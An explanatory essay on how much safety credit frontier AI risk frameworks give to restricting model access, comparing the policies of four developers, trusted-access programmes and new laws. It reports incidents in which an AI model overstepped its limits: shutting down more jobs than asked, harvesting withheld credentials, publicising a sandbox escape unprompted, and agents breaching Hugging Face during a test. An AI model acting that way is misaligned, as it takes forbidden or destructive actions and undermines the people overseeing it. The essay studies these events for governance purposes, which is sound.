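# How much safety weight restricted deployment can bear in frontier AI risk frameworks

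## What restricted deployment is and how it is meant to lower risk

Restricted deployment means letting only chosen people or organisations use an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The chosen group may be the developer's own staff, a few dozen partner companies, or any customer who passes a check. Developers restrict access when a model can do something dangerous, such as break into computer systems, and they want to use that ability without giving it to everyone. They count the restriction itself as a safety measure, reasoning that a model few people can use will do less harm. How far this is true depends on how access is restricted in practice.

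A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's knowledge and retrain it until its safety training is gone. Companies that want to keep control therefore store the weights on guarded servers and offer access through an API (application programming interface), which lets customers' software send requests and receive answers. Each request carries an API key, a secret string that identifies the customer's account. The developer can read the traffic, close an account, or add a blocking classifier, a second model that stops requests and answers on forbidden subjects. For these reasons, the UK government said in *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) that developers can do much more about misuse of an API than about misuse of published weights.

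### Frameworks, thresholds and safety cases

The largest AI developers publish frontier risk frameworks, which are policies for the most capable models of the day. Each framework sets out which capabilities count as dangerous and what must be in place before the company builds or releases a model that has them. The frameworks center on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview puts one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known chemical or biological weapons.

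The April 2026 version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* illustrates the usual sequence. Staff first test a model without its safety measures and rate its risk as moderate or lower, high, or critical. A model rates high if its release could contribute substantially to a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack with mass casualties. Meta may then release it only after safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate. Reviewers judge the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after accounting for the safeguards. If Meta does not plan to publish a model's weights, it considers how few people can access the model when testing those safeguards.

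A developer can set out such a judgement in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Meta plans to write safety cases for models that come close to being able to escape human oversight. The credit a safeguard receives is the share of risk reduction that the safety case attributes to it. A company that cites a limit of fifty user organisations as evidence of safety is claiming credit for restriction, and readers have to decide how much to grant.

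### Degrees of restriction

Restriction comes in degrees, and a single family of Anthropic models passed through four of them in less than eight months of 2026.

The tightest form of restricted deployment is internal use, where only the developer's staff can run the model. Anthropic opened an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its employees on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour. It had never before required such a review at that stage. Employees use the model for real work, including research and programming, often with access to the company's own systems.

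The next group to get access is named partners, outside organisations that the developer chooses individually and binds by contract. Anthropic gave such partners access to Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026.

In a trusted-access programme, users apply instead of being hand-picked, and those who pass vetting get a stronger model or looser safeguards than the public. OpenAI was already vetting security researchers this way by early June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). The amount of trust required can vary considerably, even within one programme. Anthropic relaunched its own scheme on 6 October 2026 with three tiers, described in *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). An individual researcher with a passport and a phone camera can apply for the lowest. The highest admits only organisations that test systems such as power grids, allows each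 of them up to 25 users, and involves the US government in every review.

Anyone may sign up for a monitored public API, so protection depends on screening requests rather than users. Strictly speaking, this is no longer restricted deployment, since nobody chooses the users, but the developer still holds the weights and records and can shut off access. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced Anthropic's release of the same underlying model to partners and to the public on 9 June 2026. Partners got Mythos 5, without the safeguards on cybersecurity. The public got Fable 5, with classifiers that pass requests on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. The classifiers also screen for distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

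At the far end, the developer publishes the weights for download and loses control of the model. GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, is the early precedent for approaching that point in steps. *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) announced that OpenAI would withhold the full model for fear of malicious use and release a smaller one. That first version was 8% of the full size, and larger ones followed over the year while selected research institutions studied the complete model, MIT Technology Review reported. In November 2019 OpenAI published the largest version, with 1.5 billion weights, and offered the staged release as a test case for developers of later, more powerful models.

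In the test case, holding back the weights gave OpenAI some months for study but did not keep the capability scarce. OpenAI found no malicious use of the versions it had released by August, which may mean that the staging worked or that the model was never very dangerous. By then it also knew of five other groups that had rebuilt the full model. *How to Share Dangerous AI* describes how two graduate students at Brown University with no background in language modelling did so too.

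In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the security think tank RUSI interprets the tiered releases of 2026 as consolidating an approach OpenAI began with GPT-2. The newer schemes do build on that approach, but the method has changed. OpenAI released GPT-2 in increasingly large sizes and eventually published the weights, whereas the newer schemes give different people the same model with different safeguards and keep the weights private throughout.

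### The release of Claude Mythos Preview

Restricted deployment became a public matter with the release of Mythos Preview. Anthropic launched the model through *Project Glasswing* (2026), a programme to let defenders repair important software before attackers had models of similar strength. Over a few weeks, Anthropic had used it to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers, in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model also chained several Linux flaws together to turn an ordinary user account into full control of the machine. It did nearly all of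 this work without human steering.

Mythos Preview could exploit software flaws as well as find them. Anthropic gave it a set of known crashes in an older version of the Firefox browser and asked for working attack code. The previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts on the same flaws. Mythos Preview succeeded reliably, although Anthropic had left out the browser's outer layers of defence. In outside tests, it completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. But that network had no active defenders, and the model failed a second simulation, of industrial control equipment. It also found no new way out of a well-configured, up-to-date sandbox (a sealed-off test computer). The evidence supports a large jump in ability, which is most dangerous to organisations with weak security.

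Eleven outside organisations joined at launch: the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. The contracts limited them to cybersecurity work. On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries.

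Anthropic did not release the model to the public because the skill that finds flaws for repair also finds them for attack, and it had no safeguard that could reliably tell the two uses apart. For partners, it ran classifiers that flagged suspicious cybersecurity requests but did not block them, reasoning that blocking would hinder trusted defenders and that the release was small enough to do without it. Blocking for biological weapons stayed in place. For cybersecurity, restricted access replaced the blocking that classifiers would otherwise have done, which is why its reliability matters so much.

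Anthropic also stated that its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require it to withhold the model. The company was therefore free to decide how tight to make the restriction and when to end it. The restriction ended quickly. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards good enough for general access to such capabilities. One week later it released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards it judged robust enough.

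### Four ways restriction can lower risk

The simplest effect of restricted deployment is that fewer people use the model. If a small share of any population would misuse it, a smaller population contains fewer such people. Fewer people also look for ways around the safeguards. The number of users is hard to infer from the number of organisations with access. Axios reported in June 2026 that more than 200 companies and governments had access to Mythos Preview, but one such company may be a small software charity and another may employ hundreds of thousands of people. The user caps in the upper tiers of Anthropic's later programme give a firmer count. Against this reduction in users, approved users often work with looser safeguards, so each could do more damage than a member of the public.

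Choosing users carefully can lower risk more than just reducing their number. Anthropic picked partners whose software many others depend on. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Such organisations have strong reasons to use the model to repair software and much to lose from a scandal. The UK government made a similar proposal in 2023, to reserve high-risk models for verified users in established companies, charities and universities. Developers can also select users for competence, and the June partners had to meet security requirements before they got access. However, vetting an organisation does not vet everyone who works there, and attackers already want to break into the firms that guard the world's critical software.

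Restriction also makes a model's use easier to trace. Every API request belongs to an account, and with restricted access the developer knows who is supposed to be using that account. Anthropic requires all traffic for Mythos 5 and models of its class to be kept for 30 days so that investigators can reconstruct attacks spread over many requests. With a few hundred customers, staff can follow up a suspicious pattern by asking the customer what the work was for, which is impractical with millions. Tracing deters people who expect to face consequences, and it shortens a campaign of misuse once somebody notices it. It does not stop the first harmful request, and the record identifies an account but may not identify the person using it.

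Finally, the developer can withdraw access. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disputed the order, but to be sure of complying, it announced the same day that it was switching both models off for every customer (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the company restored global access to Fable 5 at the end of June. No one could have carried out the order if the models' weights had been published. For this reason, the UK government advises deploying in small and reversible ways before large or irreversible ones. But withdrawing access only limits future use, so an attacker who already has a working exploit keeps it after the account closes.

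All of these effects depend on the developer controlling all access to the model and on the danger coming from the people using it. Neither condition always holds, so a risk estimate also has to cover access the developer doesn't control and danger that doesn't come from users.

### Where the remaining risk comes from

The risk that a model poses under restriction is the sum of four parts:

> **Risk under restriction = misuse by approved users + misuse after unauthorised access + misuse of stolen weights + harm the model causes by its own actions**

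Risk here means expected harm over a stated period, calculated by weighting how bad each kind of event would be by its likelihood and adding the results. Expected harms can be added even if one fault could cause several of the events, as long as no harm is counted twice. Each harm is classified by the route by which it came about. The total covers only one model and leaves out harm done with equally capable rival models. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months.

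*Misuse by approved users* is harm caused by people whom the developer meant to admit and who were truthful about their identity, such as a dishonest employee at a partner company or a security tester who uses the model against a system without permission. Restriction directly lowers this part of the risk through all four effects above, but looser safeguards for approved users tend to raise it.

*Misuse after unauthorised access* is harm by people who reach the model on the developer's servers although the developer never meant to admit them. They may steal a key, buy a resold account, apply under a false identity or come in through a partner's systems. People without approval did get into Mythos Preview. Restriction largely creates this category, because outsiders who could simply sign up under a public release must now find another way in. The gain in safety is only as large as the number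 of people whom that obstacle stops. Restriction also means fewer accounts and so fewer keys to steal, but the looser safeguards behind each key make it more worth stealing.

*Misuse of stolen weights* is harm by someone who has copied the model itself and runs it elsewhere. The developer cannot block requests to that copy with a classifier, keep a record of its use or shut it off. Restricting the list of customers barely reduces this risk, since the weights exist from the end of training however many people may send the model requests. The UK government warned for this reason that merely possessing some models may be dangerous. Protecting the weights depends on the security of the computers that hold them and the honesty of the staff who can reach them. A developer may tighten that security when it restricts access, but the two are separate safeguards and need separate evidence.

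*Harm the model causes by its own actions* requires no ill-intentioned person. An AI agent carrying out long tasks on real computers can do damage that nobody asked for. Meta judges that loss of control may be about as likely under any type of deployment, including internal use. Narrow access reduces the number of settings in which a model can go wrong, but the developer still uses the model internally, where it has the most privileges, with access to the developer's own code and infrastructure.

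Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents during internal use of Mythos Preview, nearly all with early versions. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation job, and it shut down every similar job on the server, despite specific warnings to be careful. In several others, it searched the memory of running programs and obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately kept from it. In a separate test, an early version was told to break out of a sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did both, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Only Anthropic's staff and some outside pilot users had access to these early versions, and the company admitted that it had not known how risky they were when it first let employees use them.

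## What the frameworks let restriction count for

Developers decide in their own frameworks how much credit to give a limit on access, and four current frameworks differ considerably. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Meta published its current framework on 7 April, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the oldest of the four, and the company is replacing it. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models were approaching or reaching critical thresholds that the company had only imagined when it wrote most of the framework in 2023.

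| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does limiting access change the threshold? | Not for weapons; for sabotage, the threshold depends partly on how people use the model | No | No, but Google may skip the capability test for small trials | Yes, since ratings depend partly on the planned deployment |
| What evidence must support the limit? | A "strong argument" about both product use and theft | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | A residual-risk assessment, with a safety case at critical levels | Tests against attackers suited to the deployment |
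| Do the rules reach partners' systems? | Contract review, but no security standard for partners | The threshold requirements do not mention them | No standard for partners | Vetted recipients, but no security standard for them |
| What follows if the limit fails? | An account in a later Risk Report | Since August 2026, staff must pause suspicious internal activity | A revised safety case and possibly a notice to governments | An updated public report after a major incident |

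### Whether access changes the threshold

A developer that uses restriction to determine which threshold applies may avoid the requirements for a dangerous model by offering the model to fewer people, while one that counts restriction only when judging residual risk still has to meet them.

OpenAI sets its thresholds by ability alone. In cybersecurity, a model rates High if it can automate either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. It rates Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. Who will use the model affects when safeguards become necessary. A High model needs safeguards against misuse before OpenAI offers it to outsiders. Large-scale internal use of a High cyber model requires safeguards against the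 model's own misbehaviour instead. Security controls apply in both cases. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, whatever OpenAI plans to do with it afterwards.

OpenAI first used the Critical rating for a model called Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 7 August, disclosed that the company could not rule out Critical ability, and *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. In expert-led tests, Astra had built a chain of exploits that took control of a computer when a hardened browser opened a single file. OpenAI planned to give advanced cyber access first to a small group of testers and then to defenders through a tier called Daybreak Blue. The benchmark results it published came from the version with Daybreak Blue access, not the default one, so the planned limit on access did not lower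 the rating.

Google also rates models by capability and then considers who will have access to them. Its residual-risk assessment includes the scope of a deployment, since small private deployments "may pose substantially less risk" than large public ones. But Google may skip the capability assessment for a low-risk external deployment, such as one to a few trusted testers, if its reviewers would accept the risk even from a model that had reached a dangerous level of capability. This exemption is defensible if the reviewers assume the model is as dangerous as it could plausibly be, but without the assessment they have to guess how dangerous that is.

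Google requires no deployment safeguards against misuse when a model stays inside the company. It considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with dishonest insiders. Google does assess high-risk internal use of models that substantially speed up AI research, because these models could do severe harm without an outside user.

Meta's rating depends most openly on the planned audience. Meta judges cyber ability by performance "in a given deployment scenario". For internal use, staff test the base model. For release through an app or an API, they add tools and software that help the model work through an attack. For published weights, they also retrain the model, as an attacker could. The model rates moderate or lower if its success rate over ten attempts stays below 75% in every category of simple hacking exercise. The same weights could therefore stay below 75% when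 tested for internal use but reach it when tested for publication.

Meta rates a model critical if continuing to develop it could contribute substantially to a catastrophe. It also does so if releasing the model could uniquely enable a catastrophe and Meta cannot mitigate the risk "in the proposed deployment context". The second condition depends on the deployment Meta proposes, so a model that is critical when proposed for public release might stop being critical if Meta instead proposes to give it only to, say, ten vetted laboratories.

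This is reasonable, since giving access to ten vetted laboratories is less dangerous than giving it to the whole public. But a proposal covers only the people Meta means to admit, not intruders or thieves. The development route partly addresses this. For chemical and biological weapons, Meta's critical rating covers theft of the weights, internal use and the model's own actions, all of which can cause harm before any full release.

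How much restriction counts for in Anthropic's framework varies with the danger. The thresholds for chemical and biological weapons depend on the model's abilities. The threshold for sabotage by a model also requires that people rely heavily on the model and give it extensive access to sensitive assets. Anthropic expects this threshold to apply first inside AI companies. Reducing the model's privileges there could keep it below the threshold, but limiting it to a few customers would make no difference.

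Unlike the other three companies' frameworks, Anthropic's has no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic therefore restricted Mythos Preview outside its framework, which set no standard for what the restriction had to achieve.

### Evidence that a limit works

Anthropic's recommended standard of evidence is the most demanding of the four. Starting at the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using a product or by stealing the weights. A restricted customer list helps only with the risk from product use, and Anthropic still expects a strong case that attackers cannot reliably use jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards. To guard against theft, it suggests precautions such as central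 control over third-party applications and software updates.

The standard rises with the model's abilities. Once a model could replace scarce weapons experts, the argument must also hold against well-funded groups, with security near level 4 on the five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. Once a model could automate research, the argument must cover hostile states and malicious insiders, even if the insider is Anthropic's chief executive, so limiting access to a few customers helps very little.

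All of this is advice to the whole industry, and Anthropic explicitly declines to commit to following it if other developers do not. For known chemical and biological weapons, the company promises to keep its protections at least as strong as they are now. These include classifiers that block content and controls on trusted users who are exempt from the classifiers. Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation for these weapons but does not guarantee that it will.

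An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, in effect from October 2024, stated more plainly what restriction could replace. If a system required the stronger safeguards and was meant for general access, it had to pass intensive red-teaming, in which testers try to break the protections. For internal use and for sufficiently trusted users, the policy asked for access controls and monitoring instead. Restricting access therefore excused Anthropic from proving that its other safeguards could withstand determined attack.

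In May 2025 Anthropic also removed sophisticated insiders from the thieves its security standard had to stop. It reasoned that the weapons risk came from large numbers of people having access to a model without safeguards, that a jailbreak that worked on almost any request was more likely to cause this than a theft, and that few employees were capable of stealing the model. This reasoning fails if a single thief publishes the weights, because the theft then gives many people access instead of adding one user.

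Companies measure refusals much more exactly than restriction. Meta's example of an acceptable standard is that models above its moderate level refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the requests in a biological weapons test, and at least 40% when testers use typical jailbreaks. A model that only just met the 40% standard would give unsafe answers to up to 60% of the jailbroken requests. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither company gives a comparable figure for restricted access, such as how often outsiders get in or how many individuals share an approved account, and Google gives none for its remark about small deployments. Meta may set a higher refusal standard for more dangerous models or deployments, but it would still have no separate test for any credit it gives for narrow availability.

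Meta's wording on theft of model weights is weaker for more dangerous models. For a high-risk model, Meta promises heightened access controls and security protections to prevent theft. For a critical-risk model, it promises access controls "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable", a qualification it does not apply to high-risk models. Meta also requires catastrophic risks to be within acceptable levels before development continues, which limits how far it could use this exception. Still, the wording lets Meta cite cost as an excuse for weak protection against theft, the protection that would matter most if customers had no access to the model.

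OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced Safeguards Reports, in which OpenAI staff set out their evidence. A group of senior staff then assesses the remaining risk, and the company's leaders may accept or reject its advice. An independent critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praises the clearer link between tests and safeguards but objects that OpenAI mostly sets no level of assurance, so its framework "isn't much of a commitment".

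The same objection applies to Anthropic's "strong argument" and Google's "acceptable" residual risk. Two honest reviewers could follow the rules, read the same evidence about a list of fifty partners, and reach opposite conclusions.

### Partner systems and failed limits

Developers write much less about the security of the organisations they give access to than about their own. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the Responsible Scaling Policy. Google tests its own infrastructure and lists user verification and account moderation among possible safeguards. Meta defines limited deployment as release to vetted and trustworthy outside parties, and considers security measures against unauthorised access when it tests safeguards. None of the three sets a minimum standard for a partner's security.

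A company can go further than its policy requires in a particular programme, as Anthropic did with its security requirements for the June partners in Project Glasswing. But the policy doesn't oblige the company to repeat those requirements in the next one.

Some public reporting requirements may also not apply to restricted models. Meta publishes a preparedness report, its main account of risks and safeguards, for each wide release. A limited deployment to vetted outsiders does not by itself require one, although the report for a later release must include evidence from earlier deployments. Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover publicly deployed models and the riskiest internal ones, but the company defines no category for models available only to chosen partners. It published a system card for Mythos Preview anyway. Readers who want to check the credit given to restriction therefore rely partly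 on what the developer chooses to disclose.

Anthropic, Google and Meta also name no event, such as discovering that outsiders had used the model, that would automatically end a restricted deployment. Their rules mostly require them to reconsider and report. Anthropic promises either to keep its safeguards in line with its latest Risk Report or to record noteworthy departures, usually in a later one. It publishes these reports every three to six months, which is slow if a stolen account is already in use. Google may revise its safety case after an incident, and aims to inform governments if a model past a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Meta promises to update its preparedness report promptly if the model was involved in a major incident.

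OpenAI adopted a more definite rule for internal work after agents running an unreleased model during a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes automated monitoring of the strongest models during reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts, and during tests with software tools. The monitors alert staff to a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

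A deadline of this kind creates a specific duty when a limit fails. The monitoring involved also takes computing power, which OpenAI estimates at about 20% of what the monitored work uses. But the rule applies to models acting inside the company and does not cover cases where an outsider obtains an approved customer's key.

### From fixed requirements to argued cases

Anthropic's current approach dates from version 3.0 of its policy, which replaced the previous version on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions used AI Safety Levels, each with required safeguards. When Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024, it kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. By then it had begun to replace detailed instructions with broader goals, but staff still had to put in place the safeguards each level required.

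One of Anthropic's two stated reasons for the change is that lists of controls for future models proved too rigid, because nobody yet knows exactly which tests and safeguards those models will need. The company now prefers to state what a developer must argue and which attackers the argument must cover. It still uses the levels to name protections already in use.

The second reason is competition. Anthropic argues that if one company stopped to build safeguards while others carried on without them, the least careful developers would set the pace of development and the one that stopped would lose its chance to do safety research, though it concedes that this has not yet happened. Anthropic therefore separated what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

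Flexibility is particularly useful for restricted deployment because a developer can distinguish fifty well-defended software companies from fifty small firms with shared passwords more easily in an argument than with a fixed list. But the developer both makes the argument and judges it. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good assessment, and says that outside bodies would ideally decide which arguments are adequate. For now, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide.

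Full outside review of a Risk Report is required only if the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and omits information that an outside researcher would need. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, can also request a review. Without such a request, a restricted model that was dangerous only for its cyber or weapons abilities would not require one.

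The commitment to stop has also become narrower. Anthropic now binds itself to delay a model that could automate AI research in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument for safety, it must match their overall protection. If even one of those competitors cannot make that argument, Anthropic may be bound by neither requirement, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

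Meta made a similar change in April 2026. Its previous framework told staff to "stop" at critical risk and "do not release" at high risk. The present rule lets work go ahead if mitigations are sufficient. Meta also lowered the threshold for a high rating, so that a model need only contribute substantially to a catastrophe, not uniquely enable one. More models may now be rated high risk, but that rating no longer rules out release. Restriction matters more under this rule because narrower access can be part of the case for going ahead.

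Astra tested OpenAI's fixed rule. OpenAI had promised to halt further development at Critical capability until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. On 1 September, it said it had paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach and held back certain larger runs for longer. Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August, four days before announcing that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. The company slowed down substantially, but it set the standard for resuming while still developing the model.

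OpenAI now wants safety arguments to begin earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposed that developers have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said a framework for them was in progress. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided safeguards by stage, with sandboxes for research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse for external use. A limit on customers can contribute only to the safeguards for external use.

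### Allowances for rivals' models

All four companies face the possibility that another developer will release a similar model with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI account for this in their frameworks. Google considers whether an equally capable public model already has weaker protection, in which case its own release adds less risk. It reasons similarly about theft, and may accept security below its recommended level if that level matches what others use for comparable models. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

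Anthropic requires more steps for this kind of argument. If it considers the risk from the industry's models high and justifies its own model by comparison with them, it must publish what it knows about competitors' abilities and protections, and explain the benefits of continuing. If the comparison plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve.

The comparison is reasonable for measuring how much one more model adds to the world's risk, but it does little to show whether the restriction works. Suppose a company limits a model to vetted partners and a rival then publishes an equally capable one. The risk added by opening the first model falls, but the partners' security has not improved and the total risk may have risen. A safety case that reports only the added risk would leave out both facts. Anthropic partly guards against this by promising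 to acknowledge significant risks in absolute terms, even when its own contribution is small.

### Legal duties on limited and internal use

Legislators have begun to require some of what the companies had promised voluntarily. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they review risks and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, how they protect unreleased weights, and how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also send summaries of their internal-use assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

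The California law still applies to a model restricted to partners. Giving a third party access counts as deployment unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, and a new deployment requires a public report. However, the developer decides how much risk is acceptable and how much limiting the number of customers counts towards safety. Developers generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Unauthorised access to the weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury, so a developer might not have to report an intruder who used a partner's key without causing serious harm.

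New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The shorter deadline should reveal serious failures sooner, but it does not set a standard for how well a restriction must work beforehand.

Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code counts restriction as a safeguard, such as limiting API access to vetted users at first and widening it as evidence accumulates. Signatories also agree that their safeguards should withstand adversarial pressure, given how they release the model. This is closer than the American laws come to a test of whether a limit on access works, though the Code sets no failure rate that a developer must meet.

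Companies keep these legal duties partly separate from their own frameworks. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework* for the California and EU rules. According to that document, the Preparedness Framework overlaps with it but may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the laws' computing thresholds. Anthropic likewise covers SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. A reader therefore has to consult both documents to find a developer's obligations to the public for a restricted model. The company can more easily change a promise that appears only in the voluntary document.

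## Vetting approved users and loosening their safeguards

None of the four frameworks sets a measurable standard for vetting users, so the value of vetting depends on what each trusted-access programme checks in practice. OpenAI opened its cybersecurity programme in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals and more permissive models for a few organisations. By 14 April, OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026), though these figures are not a count of users already approved. Anthropic's invitation-only programme for Mythos grew from just over 50 organisations in April to more than 200 in June.

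OpenAI's cyber programme is now called Daybreak. Its Blue tier is for everyday defence, such as reviewing code and analysing malware, and its Red tier is for customers who stage attacks on systems they have permission to test. OpenAI also built GPT-Rosalind for drug discovery and similar biological research. At launch, only vetted companies in the United States could use it, including Amgen and Moderna, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery*. Another programme covers biological work with OpenAI's general models.

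### From application to removal

Any employee can start a company's application to Daybreak, but an administrator must approve and submit it. Individuals apply separately, must be at least 18 and can request only Blue. OpenAI may vet a company as a whole instead of checking each employee's identity. For biology, it accepts only organisations, and the person applying must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply.

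Reviewers then consider why an applicant wants access. OpenAI weighs the intended use of Daybreak, the risks, and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. A biology applicant's research has to fit their institution's mission, which should make it hard for a shipping company, for example, to get help with viruses.

Approved customers accept terms of use. Daybreak customers may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and may not resell or share their access. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* deals more directly with dishonest staff. Its terms cover channels for reporting misconduct, controls such as periodic access reviews, and a named person responsible for insider threats. Customers must report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. But customers attest to the controls by ticking boxes on a form, which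 is much weaker evidence than an inspection.

After approval, safeguards loosen only when an administrator switches Daybreak on for chosen users or projects. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on 5 November, requires a separate approval and a verified security set-up, and its API accepts requests only from approved IP addresses.

OpenAI monitors use after approval, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* reported that Red customers would be closely supervised. Monitoring is harder when a customer has a zero data retention agreement, under which OpenAI does not store the customer's requests. In April the company warned that it might limit the use of permissive models under these agreements, and that it sees less of what people do when they reach its models through another company's platform. By late November it let customers with these agreements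 use GPT-6 Cyber if they had set up a system called Private Safety Processing.

OpenAI's help pages and biology terms give no expiry date for approval. Customers are reviewed again mainly when they want something stronger. For example, approval under the original cyber programme did not carry over to Red. Biology customers must also report changes to the facts in their application. An employee whose circumstances or loyalties have changed could therefore keep access for a long time unless the employer notices.

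OpenAI can suspend or end a biology customer's access at its sole discretion. In August 2026 it also corrected a fault in its own verification process for Daybreak and withdrew Blue access from the individual accounts involved, without saying how many there were. It invited those users to apply again, but its rules allowed no appeal against a failed check. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one user reported failing the new check after more than a month of approval. Unless the rules changed in between, one of the two results was probably wrong, and OpenAI had either loosened safeguards for someone who should not have had that access or shut out a legitimate defender.

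### What approval unlocks

OpenAI normally uses classifiers to screen for dangerous requests and trains its models to refuse them. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how approval affects both safeguards, using a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. By default, GPT-5.5 would not write code to exploit the flaw. For a vetted user, it wrote and documented a working exploit but refused to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version retrained to refuse less and available to fewer customers, built a tool for attacking live targets and tested it on a practice server.

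In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI later reported how often its models complete advanced cyber requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login.

| Model and access level | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, default safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

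Red approval made a very large difference to these requests, but Blue approval made almost none, because GPT-5.6 Sol refused nearly all of them even without the classifiers. The test measured compliance, although CyberScoop presented the gap as a difference in ability. Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on a harder exploit-writing test under the standard step limit, but worse on an easier test. The public model therefore already has much of the dangerous skill, and safeguards keep people from using that skill.

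OpenAI asks for more vetting as its models improve. By late November, Blue approval was enough to reduce refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but users without Red approval still had the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra.

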